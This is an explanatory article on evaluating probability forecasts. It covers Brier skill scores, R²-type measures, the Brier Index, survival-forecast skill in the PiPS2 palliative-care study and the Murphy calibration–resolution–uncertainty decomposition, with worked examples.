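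Small samples can also bias the skill score, because it divides by a noisy number. Wheatcroft gives the example of two forecasters of a continuous quantity whose errors are equally large on average. The skill score of one against the other should be 0, but its expected value over N forecasts is −2/(N − 2), or about −0.03 for 80 forecasts. Wheatcroft recommends reporting the plain difference between the two scores, which doesn't have this bias. But a difference of 0.01 is about 100% of a reference score of 0.0099 and only 4% of a reference score of 0.25, so the difference alone is a poor way to compare skill across base rates.

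### Other measures called R²

Adjusted R² does not adjust for the base rate. It corrects for the number of predictors in a regression, because a model with more predictors fits its own data better even if they are pure noise. With N cases and k predictors it is

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(N − 1)/(N − k − 1)

Adjusted R² is meant for models graded on the data they were fitted to. With ten predictors and 100 cases, it lowers an R² of 0.10 to −0.001. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer, 2023) explains that models usually look too accurate on the data they were fitted to, and recommends using an independent test set instead. Someone who states probabilities before the outcomes are known has not fitted anything to those outcomes, so their score does not need this correction.

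Statistical software often prints a "pseudo-R²" for models of yes-or-no events. The common versions use the likelihood, the probability the model assigned to the outcomes that occurred. McFadden's is one minus the ratio of the model's log-likelihood to that of the base-rate forecast, so it is also a skill score, but based on the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. Cox and Snell's version and Nagelkerke's combine the same two likelihoods differently. The values can be far apart. For the well-calibrated forecasts of 72% and 28% in the rainy town, the Brier skill score is 0.19, McFadden's measure is 0.14, Cox and Snell's is 0.18 and Nagelkerke's is 0.24. A single forecast of 0% for an event that happens also makes McFadden's measure minus infinity.

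The squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes, r², is easy to mistake for R² because the two are equal for a least-squares regression on its own data. For forecasts in general, r² is only an upper limit. The mean squared difference between two lists of numbers depends on their means, their standard deviations and their correlation. If f̄ is the average forecast, and s_f and s_o are the standard deviations of the forecasts and the outcomes, then

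BS = (f̄ − π)² + s_f² + s_o² − 2 r s_f s_o

Here s_o² is π(1 − π), the score of the base-rate forecast. Dividing everything by s_o², subtracting the result from 1 and completing the square gives an identity that Murphy published in 1988:

R² = r² − (r − s_f/s_o)² − ((f̄ − π)/s_o)²

The squared correlation measures how closely the forecasts and outcomes fit a straight line. The identity subtracts from this one penalty for forecasts that vary too much or too little, and another for forecasts that are too high or too low on average. Economists had an equivalent decomposition much earlier. According to *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026), Mincer and Zarnowitz split squared error into mean, slope and residual components in 1969. Dividing these components by the outcome variance gives Murphy's terms.

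The table uses the earlier example of a town where it rains on half of all days. The forecaster can sort the days into a wetter half, with rain on 72% of days, and a drier half, with rain on 28%. The rows differ only in the probabilities the forecaster assigns to the two halves.

| Wetter half | Drier half | r² | Penalty for spread | Penalty for average | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 28% | 0.194 | 0 | 0 | 0.194 |
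| 61% | 39% | 0.194 | 0.048 | 0 | 0.145 |
| 94% | 6% | 0.194 | 0.194 | 0 | 0 |
| 82% | 38% | 0.194 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.154 |
| 28% | 72% | 0.194 | 0.774 | 0 | −0.581 |

The squared correlation is 0.194 in every row, even the last, where the forecaster has the two halves the wrong way round. It is the R² the forecasts would have after the best straight-line correction. With forecasts of 94% and 6%, overconfidence cancels all the benefit of sorting the days correctly, so a skill score of 0 does not prove that a forecaster knows nothing.

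The World Meteorological Organization's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* requires forecasting centres to report these terms separately. Its version of the identity has extra terms for the sample size because the reference for each year is the average of the other years. According to the document, unbiased forecasts with the same spread as the outcomes have skill only if their correlation with the outcomes exceeds about 0.5. For yes-or-no events, unbiased forecasts can have that much spread only if every forecast is 0% or 100%. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who gives 0% and 100% equally often must be right on more than 75% of days to beat a constant forecast of 50%.

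### The Brier Index changes the units only

The Forecasting Research Institute's Brier Index, 1 − √BS, also puts the Brier score on a scale where higher is better and 100% is perfect. The square root puts squared errors back on the probability scale. A forecaster who gave 70.6% to everything that happened and 29.4% to everything that didn't would have an index of 70.6%. The best human forecasters on ForecastBench had that index in early 2026, when the best AI systems had 67.9%. According to Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*, the institute reported in July that AI had matched the best humans.

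The index does not take the base rate into account. The desert forecaster's Brier score of 0.05 becomes 77.6%, and the score of 0.20 in the rainy town becomes 55.3%, although the skill scores are −4.05 and 0.20. Always forecasting 1% in the desert gives an index score of 90%. Kučinskas and colleagues adjust ForecastBench's Brier scores for question difficulty, but only before they apply the index.

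The Brier Index is in effect a skill score with a coin flip as the reference. The World Meteorological Organization's rules include a square-root version of the skill score, 1 − √(BS/BS_ref). If the reference forecast is always 50%, BS_ref is 0.25 and this becomes 1 − 2√BS, which is the Brier Index rescaled so that its midpoint is 0. Setting BS_ref to π(1 − π) instead would give an index in ordinary probability units that accounts for the base rate.

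The index is not strictly proper, because on a single question it reduces to absolute error. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects an index of 58% by forecasting 70%, but 70% by forecasting 100%. With two such independent questions, forecasting 100% on both still gives a higher expected index than forecasting 70% on both (61% versus 56%). The incentive to exaggerate shrinks as the number of questions grows, because the average Brier score becomes more predictable and the square root then matters less. With ten questions, the forecast that maximizes the expected index is about 72%, and ForecastBench grades each model on hundreds.

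The skill score has a similar problem in small samples if the reference is the base rate of the sample. BS_ref then varies with the outcomes, so the same squared error lowers the score more in some cases than in others. With two events that have the same probability, the skill score is defined only if exactly one of them happens, since otherwise BS_ref is 0. A forecaster who wants the highest skill score should therefore forecast 50% for both, whatever that probability is. This distortion also fades as the sample grows, and it disappears if the reference is fixed in advance, because a proper score is still proper after being divided by a constant.

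### Rankings on one set of questions

If several forecasters answer the same questions, BS_ref is the same positive number for all of them. Each forecaster's skill score is 1 − BS/BS_ref, so a lower Brier score always means a higher skill score. Gerds's two models for the simulated patients had Brier scores of 14.8% and 14.1% and skill scores of 2.7% and 7.3%. Any other reference would have changed the skill scores but not the order.

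The Brier Index also keeps the order, as long as you average the scores before taking the square root. Kučinskas and colleagues point out that computing the index for each question and then averaging would be the same as ranking by absolute error, which generally gives a different order.

The adjustment therefore doesn't change the ranking on a leaderboard when everyone has answered every question. It matters when forecasters choose their own questions, or when someone compares one forecaster's results across subjects, years or time horizons, because BS_ref then differs between the sets of questions. In the earlier example of events with a hazard of 0.1 a year, the forecaster's Brier score was better at one year (0.12) than at five years (0.18), but the skill score is worse at one year (−0.39) than at five (0.25).

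## Skill at each horizon: survival forecasts from one day to sixty

Doctors who look after dying patients are often asked how likely a patient is to live another day, week or two months. These forecasts are a good test of the skill score because each outcome has a fixed date and the patients are the same at every horizon, so the mix of questions doesn't change as it does on forecasting sites. But the base rate still changes a great deal. In the study of cancer patients described below, nearly all survived the first day and fewer than half survived sixty days.

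### A Brier score for each date

Medical statisticians calculate a separate Brier score for each time t, counting the outcome as 1 if the patient is alive at t and 0 if not. Many models produce a whole survival curve for each patient, so t can be any day. *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* (Prince, Bommert and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a series of scores, which researchers can plot against t as a "prediction error curve". Some researchers average the curve over a period to get an "integrated" Brier score, but this hides any differences between horizons.

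The reference forecast gives every patient the same probability, the share of the whole group still alive at t. The skill score is the R² from the previous section, calculated separately at each horizon.

Asar, Fournier and Dantan (2019), in *Dynamic predictions of kidney graft survival in the presence of longitudinal outliers*, used this R² for kidney transplants. They forecast five years ahead from starting dates between one and six years after the transplant, updating the forecasts with new blood tests. The risk of failure over the next five years can differ between starting dates, so they thought raw Brier scores could be misleading. They took the R² from *An R2-curve for evaluating the accuracy of dynamic predictions* (2018), which proposed plotting it over time to show how much accuracy improves as more information about a patient becomes available.

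### Patients lost to follow-up

Researchers often lose contact with patients before t, or the study ends first. These patients are censored, meaning that they were alive when last seen but their status at t is unknown. Leaving them out biases the results, because patients who live longer have more time to drop out, so early deaths are over-represented among the patients who remain.

Suppose a study follows ten patients for 30 days. Two die on day 5, three move away on day 10, one dies on day 20 and four are alive on day 30. Of the seven whose outcome is known, four survived, or 57%. The Kaplan–Meier method also counts the other three until they moved away. For each day on which someone died, it calculates the share of patients still being followed who survived that day, then multiplies these shares. Eight of ten survived day 5 and four of the remaining five survived day 20, so the estimate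 of 30-day survival is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

The Brier score needs a matching adjustment. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) credits the standard one to Graf and colleagues in 1999. Patients lost before t get a weight of zero, and the others get a weight of one divided by their probability of remaining under observation until death or t, whichever came first. In the example, three of the eight patients still alive on day 10 moved away, so that probability is 5/8 from then on.

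| Patients | Number | Weight each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died on day 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Moved away on day 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Died on day 20 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Alive on day 30 | 4 | 1.6 | 6.4 |

The weights add up to ten, the original number of patients, and the survivors have 64% of the total, which matches the Kaplan–Meier estimate. A constant forecast of 64% has a weighted Brier score of 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.230. The reference score is therefore still π(1 − π), with the Kaplan–Meier estimate as π.

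Real studies can lose far more patients than this. Asar and colleagues had 2,523 patients in their test sample one year after the transplant. Over the next five years, 291 grafts failed, 781 patients were known to have a working graft throughout, and the other 1,451 were censored. The failure rate is 11.5% if none of the censored patients' grafts failed, and 27.1% if we exclude the censored patients. The reference score is 0.10 in the first case and 0.20 in the second, so the skill score depends heavily on how the censored patients are treated.

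Simple Kaplan–Meier weights assume that dropping out is unrelated to a patient's prospects. If the sickest patients are the most likely to leave, the estimated survival curve is too high and the weights are wrong. *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring* (2026) drops this assumption and calculates upper and lower bounds for the integrated Brier score instead of a single value. Prince and colleagues studied whether to estimate the weights from the data used to fit the model or from the data used to test it. They found that the choice usually matters little, but preferred the test data in some cases, such as small samples.

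The reference also needs care when another kind of event can prevent the one being forecast. A patient who dies of a heart attack, for example, can no longer die of cancer. Mozumder, Booth and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration of cause-specific absolute risk for external validation*, account for competing causes with the Aalen–Johansen estimator. Kattan and Gerds used the same estimator for their four-year forecasts of prostate cancer progression, where it gave an overall risk of 48.1%. The reference score was therefore 0.481 × 0.519 = 0.250, which they report as 25.0%.

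None of this is necessary if researchers know what happened to every patient. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is then the proportion alive at t. *Poisson Super Learning For Survival And Competing Risks* (2026), for example, uses the observed proportion of events within five years as the reference in its simulations, because the simulated event times are all known.

### Doctors and nurses in the PiPS2 study

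The Prognosis in Palliative care Study II (PiPS2) recruited 1,833 adults with incurable cancer at 27 sites in England and Wales between 2016 and 2018. Shortly after a patient joined, a doctor and a nurse independently estimated the probability that the patient would survive 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 and 60 days. About 431 doctors and 777 nurses took part. Most had known the patient for less than a week, and 13% of the doctors' forecasts were for patients the doctor had never met. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* (Stone, Chu and colleagues, 2022) reports the Brier scores.

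The study followed everyone for at least three months or until death, so censoring isn't a problem at these horizons. The reference score is the proportion who survived times the proportion who died. At one day, it is 0.975 × 0.025 = 0.0244, and the doctors' skill score is 1 − 0.016/0.0244 = 0.34. Stone and colleagues did not publish the reference and skill columns below, which are calculated from their paper's rounded figures.

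| Time horizon | Survived | Reference score | Doctors' Brier score | Doctors' skill | Nurses' Brier score | Nurses' skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 97.5% | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.34 | 0.017 | 0.30 |
| 3 days | 94.1% | 0.056 | 0.036 | 0.35 | 0.040 | 0.28 |
| 7 days | 86.3% | 0.118 | 0.070 | 0.41 | 0.071 | 0.40 |
| 15 days | 75.0% | 0.188 | 0.129 | 0.31 | 0.143 | 0.24 |
| 30 days | 60.3% | 0.239 | 0.169 | 0.29 | 0.192 | 0.20 |
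| 60 days | 43.2% | 0.245 | 0.183 | 0.25 | 0.201 | 0.18 |

The doctors' raw score was more than eleven times as high at sixty days as at one day, but their skill score was only about a quarter lower. Most of the rise in the raw score came from the base rate, since the reference score rose tenfold over the same period. Between one day and seven, the doctors' raw score more than quadrupled while their skill score rose.

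The reference score peaked at 0.25 at day 45, by which time half of the patients had died, and it would fall again at longer horizons. Only about a quarter of the patients lived past day 140, so the reference score at that horizon would be about 0.19, the same as at fifteen days. The doctors' raw scores might well have improved too if they had made forecasts that far ahead.

The doctors' seven-day probability forecasts had a skill score of 0.41. Doctors also estimated survival in weeks, and they put 122 patients in the category of less than one week. Of these, 94 died within the week, but so did 148 patients whom doctors had put in a longer category. Treating these estimates as forecasts of 0% or 100%, and leaving out 24 patients with no estimate, would give a Brier score of 0.097 and a skill score of 0.16. The probabilities had a much better Brier score, 0.070, because doctors could use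 them to express a raised risk of death without predicting that the patient would die.

On average, the probabilities were close to the observed survival rates, and Stone and colleagues call them "remarkably accurate" for the sample as a whole. But the doctors were a little too pessimistic. They gave an average probability of 95.5% for surviving one day, when 97.5% of patients did, so they expected 4.5% of patients to die and only 2.5% did. This error hardly affects the skill score, because it adds only 0.02² = 0.0004 to a Brier score of 0.016. The effect was largest at three days, where removing the average error would raise the doctors' skill score from 0.35 to 0.37.

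### The published skill scores

Stone and colleagues published skill scores under the name "index of predictive accuracy". They define the index in the usual way, with a reference model that gives every patient the overall probability of survival. But the published values for doctors, which run from 0.984 at one day to 0.578 at sixty, don't follow from this definition. The doctors' Brier score at one day was 0.016, so a skill score of 0.984 would require a reference score of 0.016/(1 − 0.984) = 1, but the base-rate forecast can't score worse than 0.25.

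The published values match a different formula:

1 − BS/(proportion who survived)

At fifteen days, this formula gives 1 − 0.129/0.750 = 0.828, the published value, while the paper's definition gives 1 − 0.129/(0.750 × 0.250) = 0.312. The first formula matches the published values for doctors and nurses at all six horizons to within about 0.002. The most likely explanation is that someone divided by the reference model's forecast instead of its Brier score, but the paper doesn't include the calculation.

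Dividing by the proportion who survived amounts to using a very poor reference forecast. A forecast that gives every patient a 0% chance of survival has a Brier score equal to the proportion who survived. The published scores therefore measure how much the doctors improved on a forecast that every patient would be dead by the forecast date, even when that was the next day.

This also means that a forecaster with no information about individual patients gets a high score. If s is the proportion who survived, the base-rate forecast has a Brier score of s(1 − s), and the mistaken formula turns this into a score of 1 − (1 − s) = s.

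| Time horizon | Doctors, as published | Doctors, 1 − BS/survival | Base-rate forecast, same formula | Doctors, recalculated skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.975 | 0.34 |
| 3 days | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.941 | 0.35 |
| 7 days | 0.921 | 0.919 | 0.863 | 0.41 |
| 15 days | 0.828 | 0.828 | 0.750 | 0.31 |
| 30 days | 0.720 | 0.720 | 0.603 | 0.29 |
| 60 days | 0.578 | 0.576 | 0.432 | 0.25 |

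At one day, giving every patient a 97.5% chance of survival would have scored 0.975, so the doctors' nearly perfect 0.984 is less impressive than it looks. Stone and colleagues say that a model scoring 0 or below is useless, which is true of the index they defined but not of the values they published.

The mistake doesn't affect the Brier scores. Doctors still outperform nurses at every horizon, and both groups still beat the base rate. But the published skill values make the forecasts look far better than they were, and those values fall steadily as the horizon lengthens. Stone and colleagues call the decline in performance at longer horizons an illustration of the "horizon effect". The recalculated values rise between one day and seven for both groups, then decline.

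The journal does not appear to have corrected the paper. A *Correction* (2021) to another PiPS2 paper deals only with a file that the publisher had included by mistake.

### Which differences are real?

Only about 46 of the patients died on the first day, so the one-day skill score is very uncertain. Stone and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.013 to 0.020 for the doctors' one-day Brier score. If we hold the reference score fixed at 0.0244, that interval gives skill scores from 1 − 0.020/0.0244 = 0.18 to 1 − 0.013/0.0244 = 0.47. Rounding in the published figures alone allows any value from 0.31 to 0.38. The next table applies the same method to every horizon.

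| Time horizon | Doctors' skill, 95% interval | Nurses' skill, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.18 to 0.47 | 0.10 to 0.47 |
| 3 days | 0.24 to 0.44 | 0.17 to 0.41 |
| 7 days | 0.34 to 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.47 |
| 15 days | 0.26 to 0.37 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| 30 days | 0.26 to 0.34 | 0.15 to 0.24 |
| 60 days | 0.21 to 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.23 |

The best-supported difference is the fall in skill between seven days and sixty. For doctors the fall was 0.15, with an interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.23 if we treat the two scores as independent. For nurses it was larger, and their skill had clearly fallen by fifteen days. The doctors' seven-day interval overlaps their fifteen-day interval and is only just separate from their thirty-day one.

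The data can't show that skill peaked at seven days, because the one-day and three-day intervals both include the doctors' seven-day score of 0.41. The data also can't establish the fall in skill of about a quarter between one day and sixty, because the interval for that difference includes zero, running from about −0.06 to 0.24. But the rise in the raw Brier score over the same period is far too large to be chance.

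Doctors and nurses forecast for the same patients, so they are easier to compare at a given horizon. Their scores were almost identical at seven days. At thirty days the doctors did clearly better, with a skill score of 0.29 against the nurses' 0.20, and the intervals for the two groups' Brier scores don't overlap.

These intervals are approximate because they hold the reference score fixed, although more deaths on the first day would normally have raised both it and the doctors' Brier score. The scores at different horizons also aren't independent, since a patient who unexpectedly dies in the first week counts as an error at sixty days too. A better method would be to draw many random samples of patients from the study, with replacement, and recalculate both Brier scores and the difference in skill for each sample. Other researchers can try this because Stone and colleagues released the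 PiPS2 dataset into the public domain. Accounting for clinicians who assessed several patients would be harder, because the study did not record who the clinicians were. Stone and colleagues had to estimate their number by matching details such as age, gender and workplace.

Even a well-established fall in the skill score from seven days to sixty would not prove that doctors are worse at distinguishing patients who will survive from those who will die at the longer horizon. The score can change with the base rate even when that ability stays the same.

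## Calibration, resolution and uncertainty: the Murphy decomposition

A doctor's skill score can fall at longer horizons because the doctor gets worse at telling which patients will die, or because the stated probabilities drift away from the actual death rates. The skill score alone can't show which of these happened. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts that can:

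BS = REL − RES + UNC

Miscalibration (REL) is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the event frequencies that follow them. Resolution (RES) is the mean squared distance of those frequencies from the overall base rate, π. Uncertainty (UNC) is π(1 − π), the Brier score of the base-rate forecast. A good forecaster has a low REL and a high RES, but no forecaster can influence UNC. Murphy called REL "reliability", which is confusing because a high value is bad.

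### Deriving the formula

Sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability, so that all the 10% forecasts are together, all the 20% forecasts are together, and so on. Group k contains n_k forecasts of f_k, and the event happened in a share ō_k of them. Within a group the forecast is constant, so the earlier formula for a constant forecast gives the group's Brier score:

(f_k − ō_k)² + ō_k(1 − ō_k)

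Now average over the groups, weighting each by its share of the N forecasts:

BS = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − ō_k)² + Σ (n_k/N) ō_k(1 − ō_k)

The sum on the left is REL. The sum on the right is the score the forecaster would have got by replacing each stated probability with the frequency that actually followed it. Because the weighted average of the group frequencies is π, this sum equals π − Σ (n_k/N) ō_k². The mean of a set of squares is the square of the mean plus the variance, so

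Σ (n_k/N) ō_k² = π² + Σ (n_k/N)(ō_k − π)² = π² + RES

The sum on the right is therefore π − π² − RES, or UNC − RES, and adding REL completes the formula.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a shorter route. Take the original forecasts, the recalibrated ones (each stated probability replaced by its group's frequency) and the constant base-rate forecast, and calculate the Brier score of all three. Then

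REL = BS(original) − BS(recalibrated)

RES = BS(base rate) − BS(recalibrated)

UNC = BS(base rate)

REL is what the forecaster loses by stating the wrong numbers, and RES is how far the forecasts would beat the base rate if the numbers were right. Dividing the whole formula by UNC and subtracting from 1 gives the skill score:

skill = 1 − BS/UNC = (RES − REL)/UNC

Skill is positive only if RES is larger than REL. The ratio RES/UNC is the skill the forecaster would have after perfect recalibration, and REL/UNC is the skill lost to miscalibration. The R² identity described earlier makes a similar split, but it corrects the forecasts with a straight line, whereas Murphy's decomposition corrects each stated probability separately. That identity follows from an earlier formula, Yates's covariance decomposition, which doesn't require grouping the forecasts. In *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates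 covariance decomposition*, Hebling Vieira (2026) rewrites this formula as three terms that are never negative: a mismatch in spread, a shortfall in correlation and a squared average error.

### Zero skill, but some information

Suppose a forecaster gives 50 events a 10% chance and another 50 events a 50% chance. Ten events happen in the 10% group and twenty in the 50% group, so the frequencies are 20% and 40% and the base rate is 30%.

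REL = ½(0.10 − 0.20)² + ½(0.50 − 0.40)² = 0.01

RES = ½(0.20 − 0.30)² + ½(0.40 − 0.30)² = 0.01

UNC = 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21

The Brier score is 0.01 − 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.21, exactly what a constant forecast of 30% would have scored.

| Forecasts | REL | RES | UNC | BS | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Recalibrated to 20% and 40% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

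The forecaster and the constant forecast both have a skill score of zero, but only the forecaster can tell likelier events from less likely ones. Events were twice as common in the 50% group as in the 10% group. Recalibration would improve the forecaster's Brier score only slightly, from 0.21 to 0.20, and only on future questions where the same pattern of errors continues.

REL squares the gaps, so it doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. In the example the forecasts were too extreme, but REL would also be 0.01 if every forecast had been ten points too low. RES depends on how the forecaster groups the events, not on the probabilities assigned to the groups. In the rainy town, a forecaster who swaps the probabilities for the wetter and drier days has the same RES, 0.048, as one who gets them right. The mistake appears only in REL, which is 0.194 instead of zero.

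### Perfect calibration with no skill

A forecaster who knows only the base rate can be perfectly calibrated. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine asking "Will Cardinal X become Pope?" about each of the 100 cardinals in a conclave. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%, which is perfectly calibrated because exactly one of the 100 becomes Pope. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. If a front-runner wins, the event happens for one in five of the cardinals given 10% and for none of those given 0.5%, so the second forecaster is less well calibrated. Paleka and colleagues nevertheless consider the second forecast more useful, and credit the general argument to a 2023 essay by Eigil Rischel.

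The decomposition supports them.

| | 1% each | Front-runners favoured, one wins | Front-runners favoured, outsider wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| REL | 0 | 0.00052 | 0.00053 |
| RES | 0 | 0.00190 | 0.00001 |
| UNC | 0.00990 | 0.00990 | 0.00990 |
| BS | 0.00990 | 0.00852 | 0.01042 |
| Skill | 0 | 14% | −5% |

As the last column shows, one conclave is a single draw. The forecaster who favours the front-runners scores better on average if the chance that one of the five wins is above about 28%, and the forecast puts that chance at 50%.

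The miscalibration here is also largely an artifact of scoring a single conclave. At 10% each, the five front-runners have an expected total of 0.5 wins, but a conclave elects either one of them or none. The observed frequency in that group is therefore either 20% or 0%, never 10%, so even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would look miscalibrated.

Something similar happened with real image classifiers, which assign a probability to each category a picture might belong to. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) ranked methods of recalibrating them by calibration error alone, and a simple binning method did best. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) reanalysed their data with a score decomposition. On pictures in 100 categories, the binning method cut miscalibration from 0.00039 to 0.00003 but also cut discrimination from 0.00702 to 0.00128, so the Brier score rose from 0.00327 to 0.00865.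 With UNC at 0.0099, the skill score fell from 67% to 13%. The share of pictures classified correctly fell from 78% to 48%.

Bank regulators face a similar problem when they check whether a bank's forecasts of extreme losses are calibrated, for example whether losses exceed the 1% level on about 1% of days. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* compares several such forecasts for a US stock index future, using a score suited to them instead of the Brier score. The model with the best score, which used intraday trading data, failed a calibration test. A crude method based on the previous 250 trading days passed despite having the worst score. It discriminated less than a third as well as the best-scoring model and was slow to react to crises.

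### Open Philanthropy's forecasts

Staff at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy often attach probabilities to statements about a grant, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will have staff in at least two more European countries by a given date. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 forecasts and scored 743 of them as true or false, according to Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*. Of these, 382 came true, a base rate of 51%. The decomposition appears in the slides for a talk, Prieto (2022), *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*:

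0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217

The skill score is therefore 1 − 0.217/0.250, or about 13%. Perfect recalibration would raise it only to about 15%. The square root of REL, which is on the ordinary probability scale, is about 0.06, so the typical gap between the probabilities staff gave and how often the statements came true was around six percentage points. The gap was largest for the eight statements that staff gave more than 90%, of which only five came true.

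The forecasts beat 0.250 entirely because of their resolution, and miscalibration slightly reduces the improvement. Prieto writes that the score is "mostly driven by good calibration", but a perfectly calibrated forecaster with no resolution would score exactly 0.250. Prieto is right that resolution has more room for improvement, since it could in principle reach 0.250.

Resolution may have been so low because staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes. Prieto passes on a colleague's guess that people can become well calibrated through reflection and training, whereas resolution requires gathering information about each question. The figures may overstate how well staff forecast, because the person who made a forecast usually scored it too, and another 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring and may differ from the rest.

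Prieto found no clear relation between accuracy and time horizon. About half of the forecasts had horizons of two years or less, and 13% had horizons of four years or more. Prieto suggests this is because staff avoid long-range questions that seem hopeless to predict, so the ones they choose are easier than average. The decomposition pools all horizons, so it can't rule out other explanations. For example, if 65% of the long-range statements had come true, their UNC would have been 0.228. Staff could then have lost more than half of their resolution at long range without any change in the Brier score.

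### Resolution has a ceiling

RES can't exceed UNC, because UNC − RES is the Brier score of the recalibrated forecasts, and a Brier score can't be negative. RES equals UNC only if every group consists entirely of events or entirely of non-events.

Because the ceiling depends on the base rate, raw values of RES from different base rates are not comparable. For events that happen 5% of the time, a forecaster with perfect foresight has a RES of 0.0475. In the town where it rains half the time, the forecaster who says 72% and 28% has a slightly higher RES, 0.0484, while still being wrong about many days. The conclave forecast has a RES of 0.0019 if a front-runner wins, about a twentieth of Open Philanthropy's 0.037. As a share of the ceiling it is higher, at 19% against 15%. (Pooling questions with different base rates adds to RES as well, even if the forecaster knows only which type of question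 is which.)

All three parts changed at once in *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (Area, Moreno-Sandoval and Porta-Zamorano, 2026). The study simulated the spread of new words between communities, fitted a model to the first 30 periods and forecast whether a word would be recorded in each community in each of the next 30. It ran two tests of 30 simulated datasets each, one with data that followed the model's assumptions and one with data that did not. The UNC row below follows from the published base rates.

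| | Assumptions correct | Assumptions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 90.2% | 84.3% |
| UNC | 0.088 | 0.132 |
| REL | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| RES | 0.0207 | 0.0175 |
| Brier score | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Skill score | 0.240 | 0.133 |

The Brier score rose by 0.048, and the change in the base rate accounts for 0.044 of that. The forecasts did get worse, since the skill score nearly halved, but the raw scores alone greatly exaggerate the decline. Calibration was almost perfect in both tests, so nearly all of the loss was in resolution.

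Area and colleagues report that resolution fell by about 15%, from 0.0207 to 0.0175. This figure understates the fall because uncertainty (UNC), the upper limit on resolution, rose by half. As a share of UNC, resolution fell from 23% to 13%, a drop of more than 40%. The published components don't add up exactly to the Brier scores, which Area and colleagues attribute to rounding and binning. They also warn that the forecasts within a simulated dataset are not independent, and that most of the forecasts were close to 100%, so the tests provide little evidence about calibration at low probabilities.

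### Bins and small samples

Murphy's formula is exact when forecasters use a limited set of values, such as multiples of 10%. Many models produce probabilities like 0.3172 that never repeat. Every group then contains one forecast, so its event frequency is 0 or 1. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that REL then equals the Brier score and RES equals UNC, whatever the forecasts were. A random guesser would appear to have perfect resolution. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) calls a decomposition with this fault useless in practice.

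Researchers usually group the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, so the results depend on the choice of bins. Prieto published the number of true and false statements in each ten-point bin, so anyone can recalculate Open Philanthropy's resolution with wider bins.

| Bins | RES |
|---|---|
| Ten (0–10%, 10–20%, …) | 0.037 |
| Five (0–20%, 20–40%, …) | 0.032 |
| Two (up to 50%, over 50%) | 0.028 |

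Wide bins lose information. With only two bins, recalibration would replace every forecast with either 35% or 68%, and the Brier score would be 0.222, worse than the original 0.217. Siegert's formula for REL would then give a negative number. In such cases, Siegert advises keeping the original forecasts and treating REL as zero.

If we bin the forecasts and use the average forecast in each bin as f_k, the three parts add up to the Brier score of those averages, not of the original forecasts. The discrepancy is often tiny. It was less than 0.0001 in Siegert's example of 27 yearly forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the one before. Siegert's score differences add up to the original score because their REL term includes the discrepancy.

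The recalibration method mattered much more in that example. The Brier score was 0.139 and UNC was 0.241, so the skill score was 0.42.

| Recalibration method | REL | RES |
|---|---|---|
| Five bins | 0.022 | 0.125 |
| Smooth curve (logistic regression) | 0.010 | 0.113 |

The choice of method more than doubles REL, while the skill score stays the same because it doesn't involve recalibration.

Narrow bins create the opposite problem, because chance differences between small groups inflate both REL and RES. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 30% on ten occasions will usually see some number of events other than three, and the gap counts as miscalibration. If the outcomes are independent, the REL that such a forecaster can expect from chance alone is roughly

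(1/N) × Σ f_k(1 − f_k)

where the sum has one term for each bin. For Siegert's 27 forecasts in five bins this comes to about 0.03, which is more than the measured 0.022. The binned figures therefore provide no evidence that the forecasts were miscalibrated. For Open Philanthropy's 743 forecasts in ten bins it is between 0.002 and 0.003, so chance could account for more than half of the measured 0.004.

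RES rises by almost the same amount, because groups with identical true probabilities still have different observed frequencies. The two biases largely cancel in RES − REL, so small samples bias the skill score much less than they bias RES and REL separately. Ferro and Fricker published a bias-corrected version of the decomposition in 2012.

### A remedy without bins

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, proposed letting the data choose the groups. Their method, CORP, assumes only that events are at least as frequent after a higher forecast as after a lower one. Fitting frequencies under this constraint is called isotonic regression. An algorithm sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and starts with each in its own group. It then merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower one has the higher event frequency, and stops when the frequencies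 no longer fall from any group to the next.

The five rain forecasts scored by hand at the start show how this works.

| Forecast | Outcome | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | dry | 0% |
| 20% | dry | 0% |
| 50% | rain | 50% |
| 70% | dry | 50% |
| 90% | rain | 100% |

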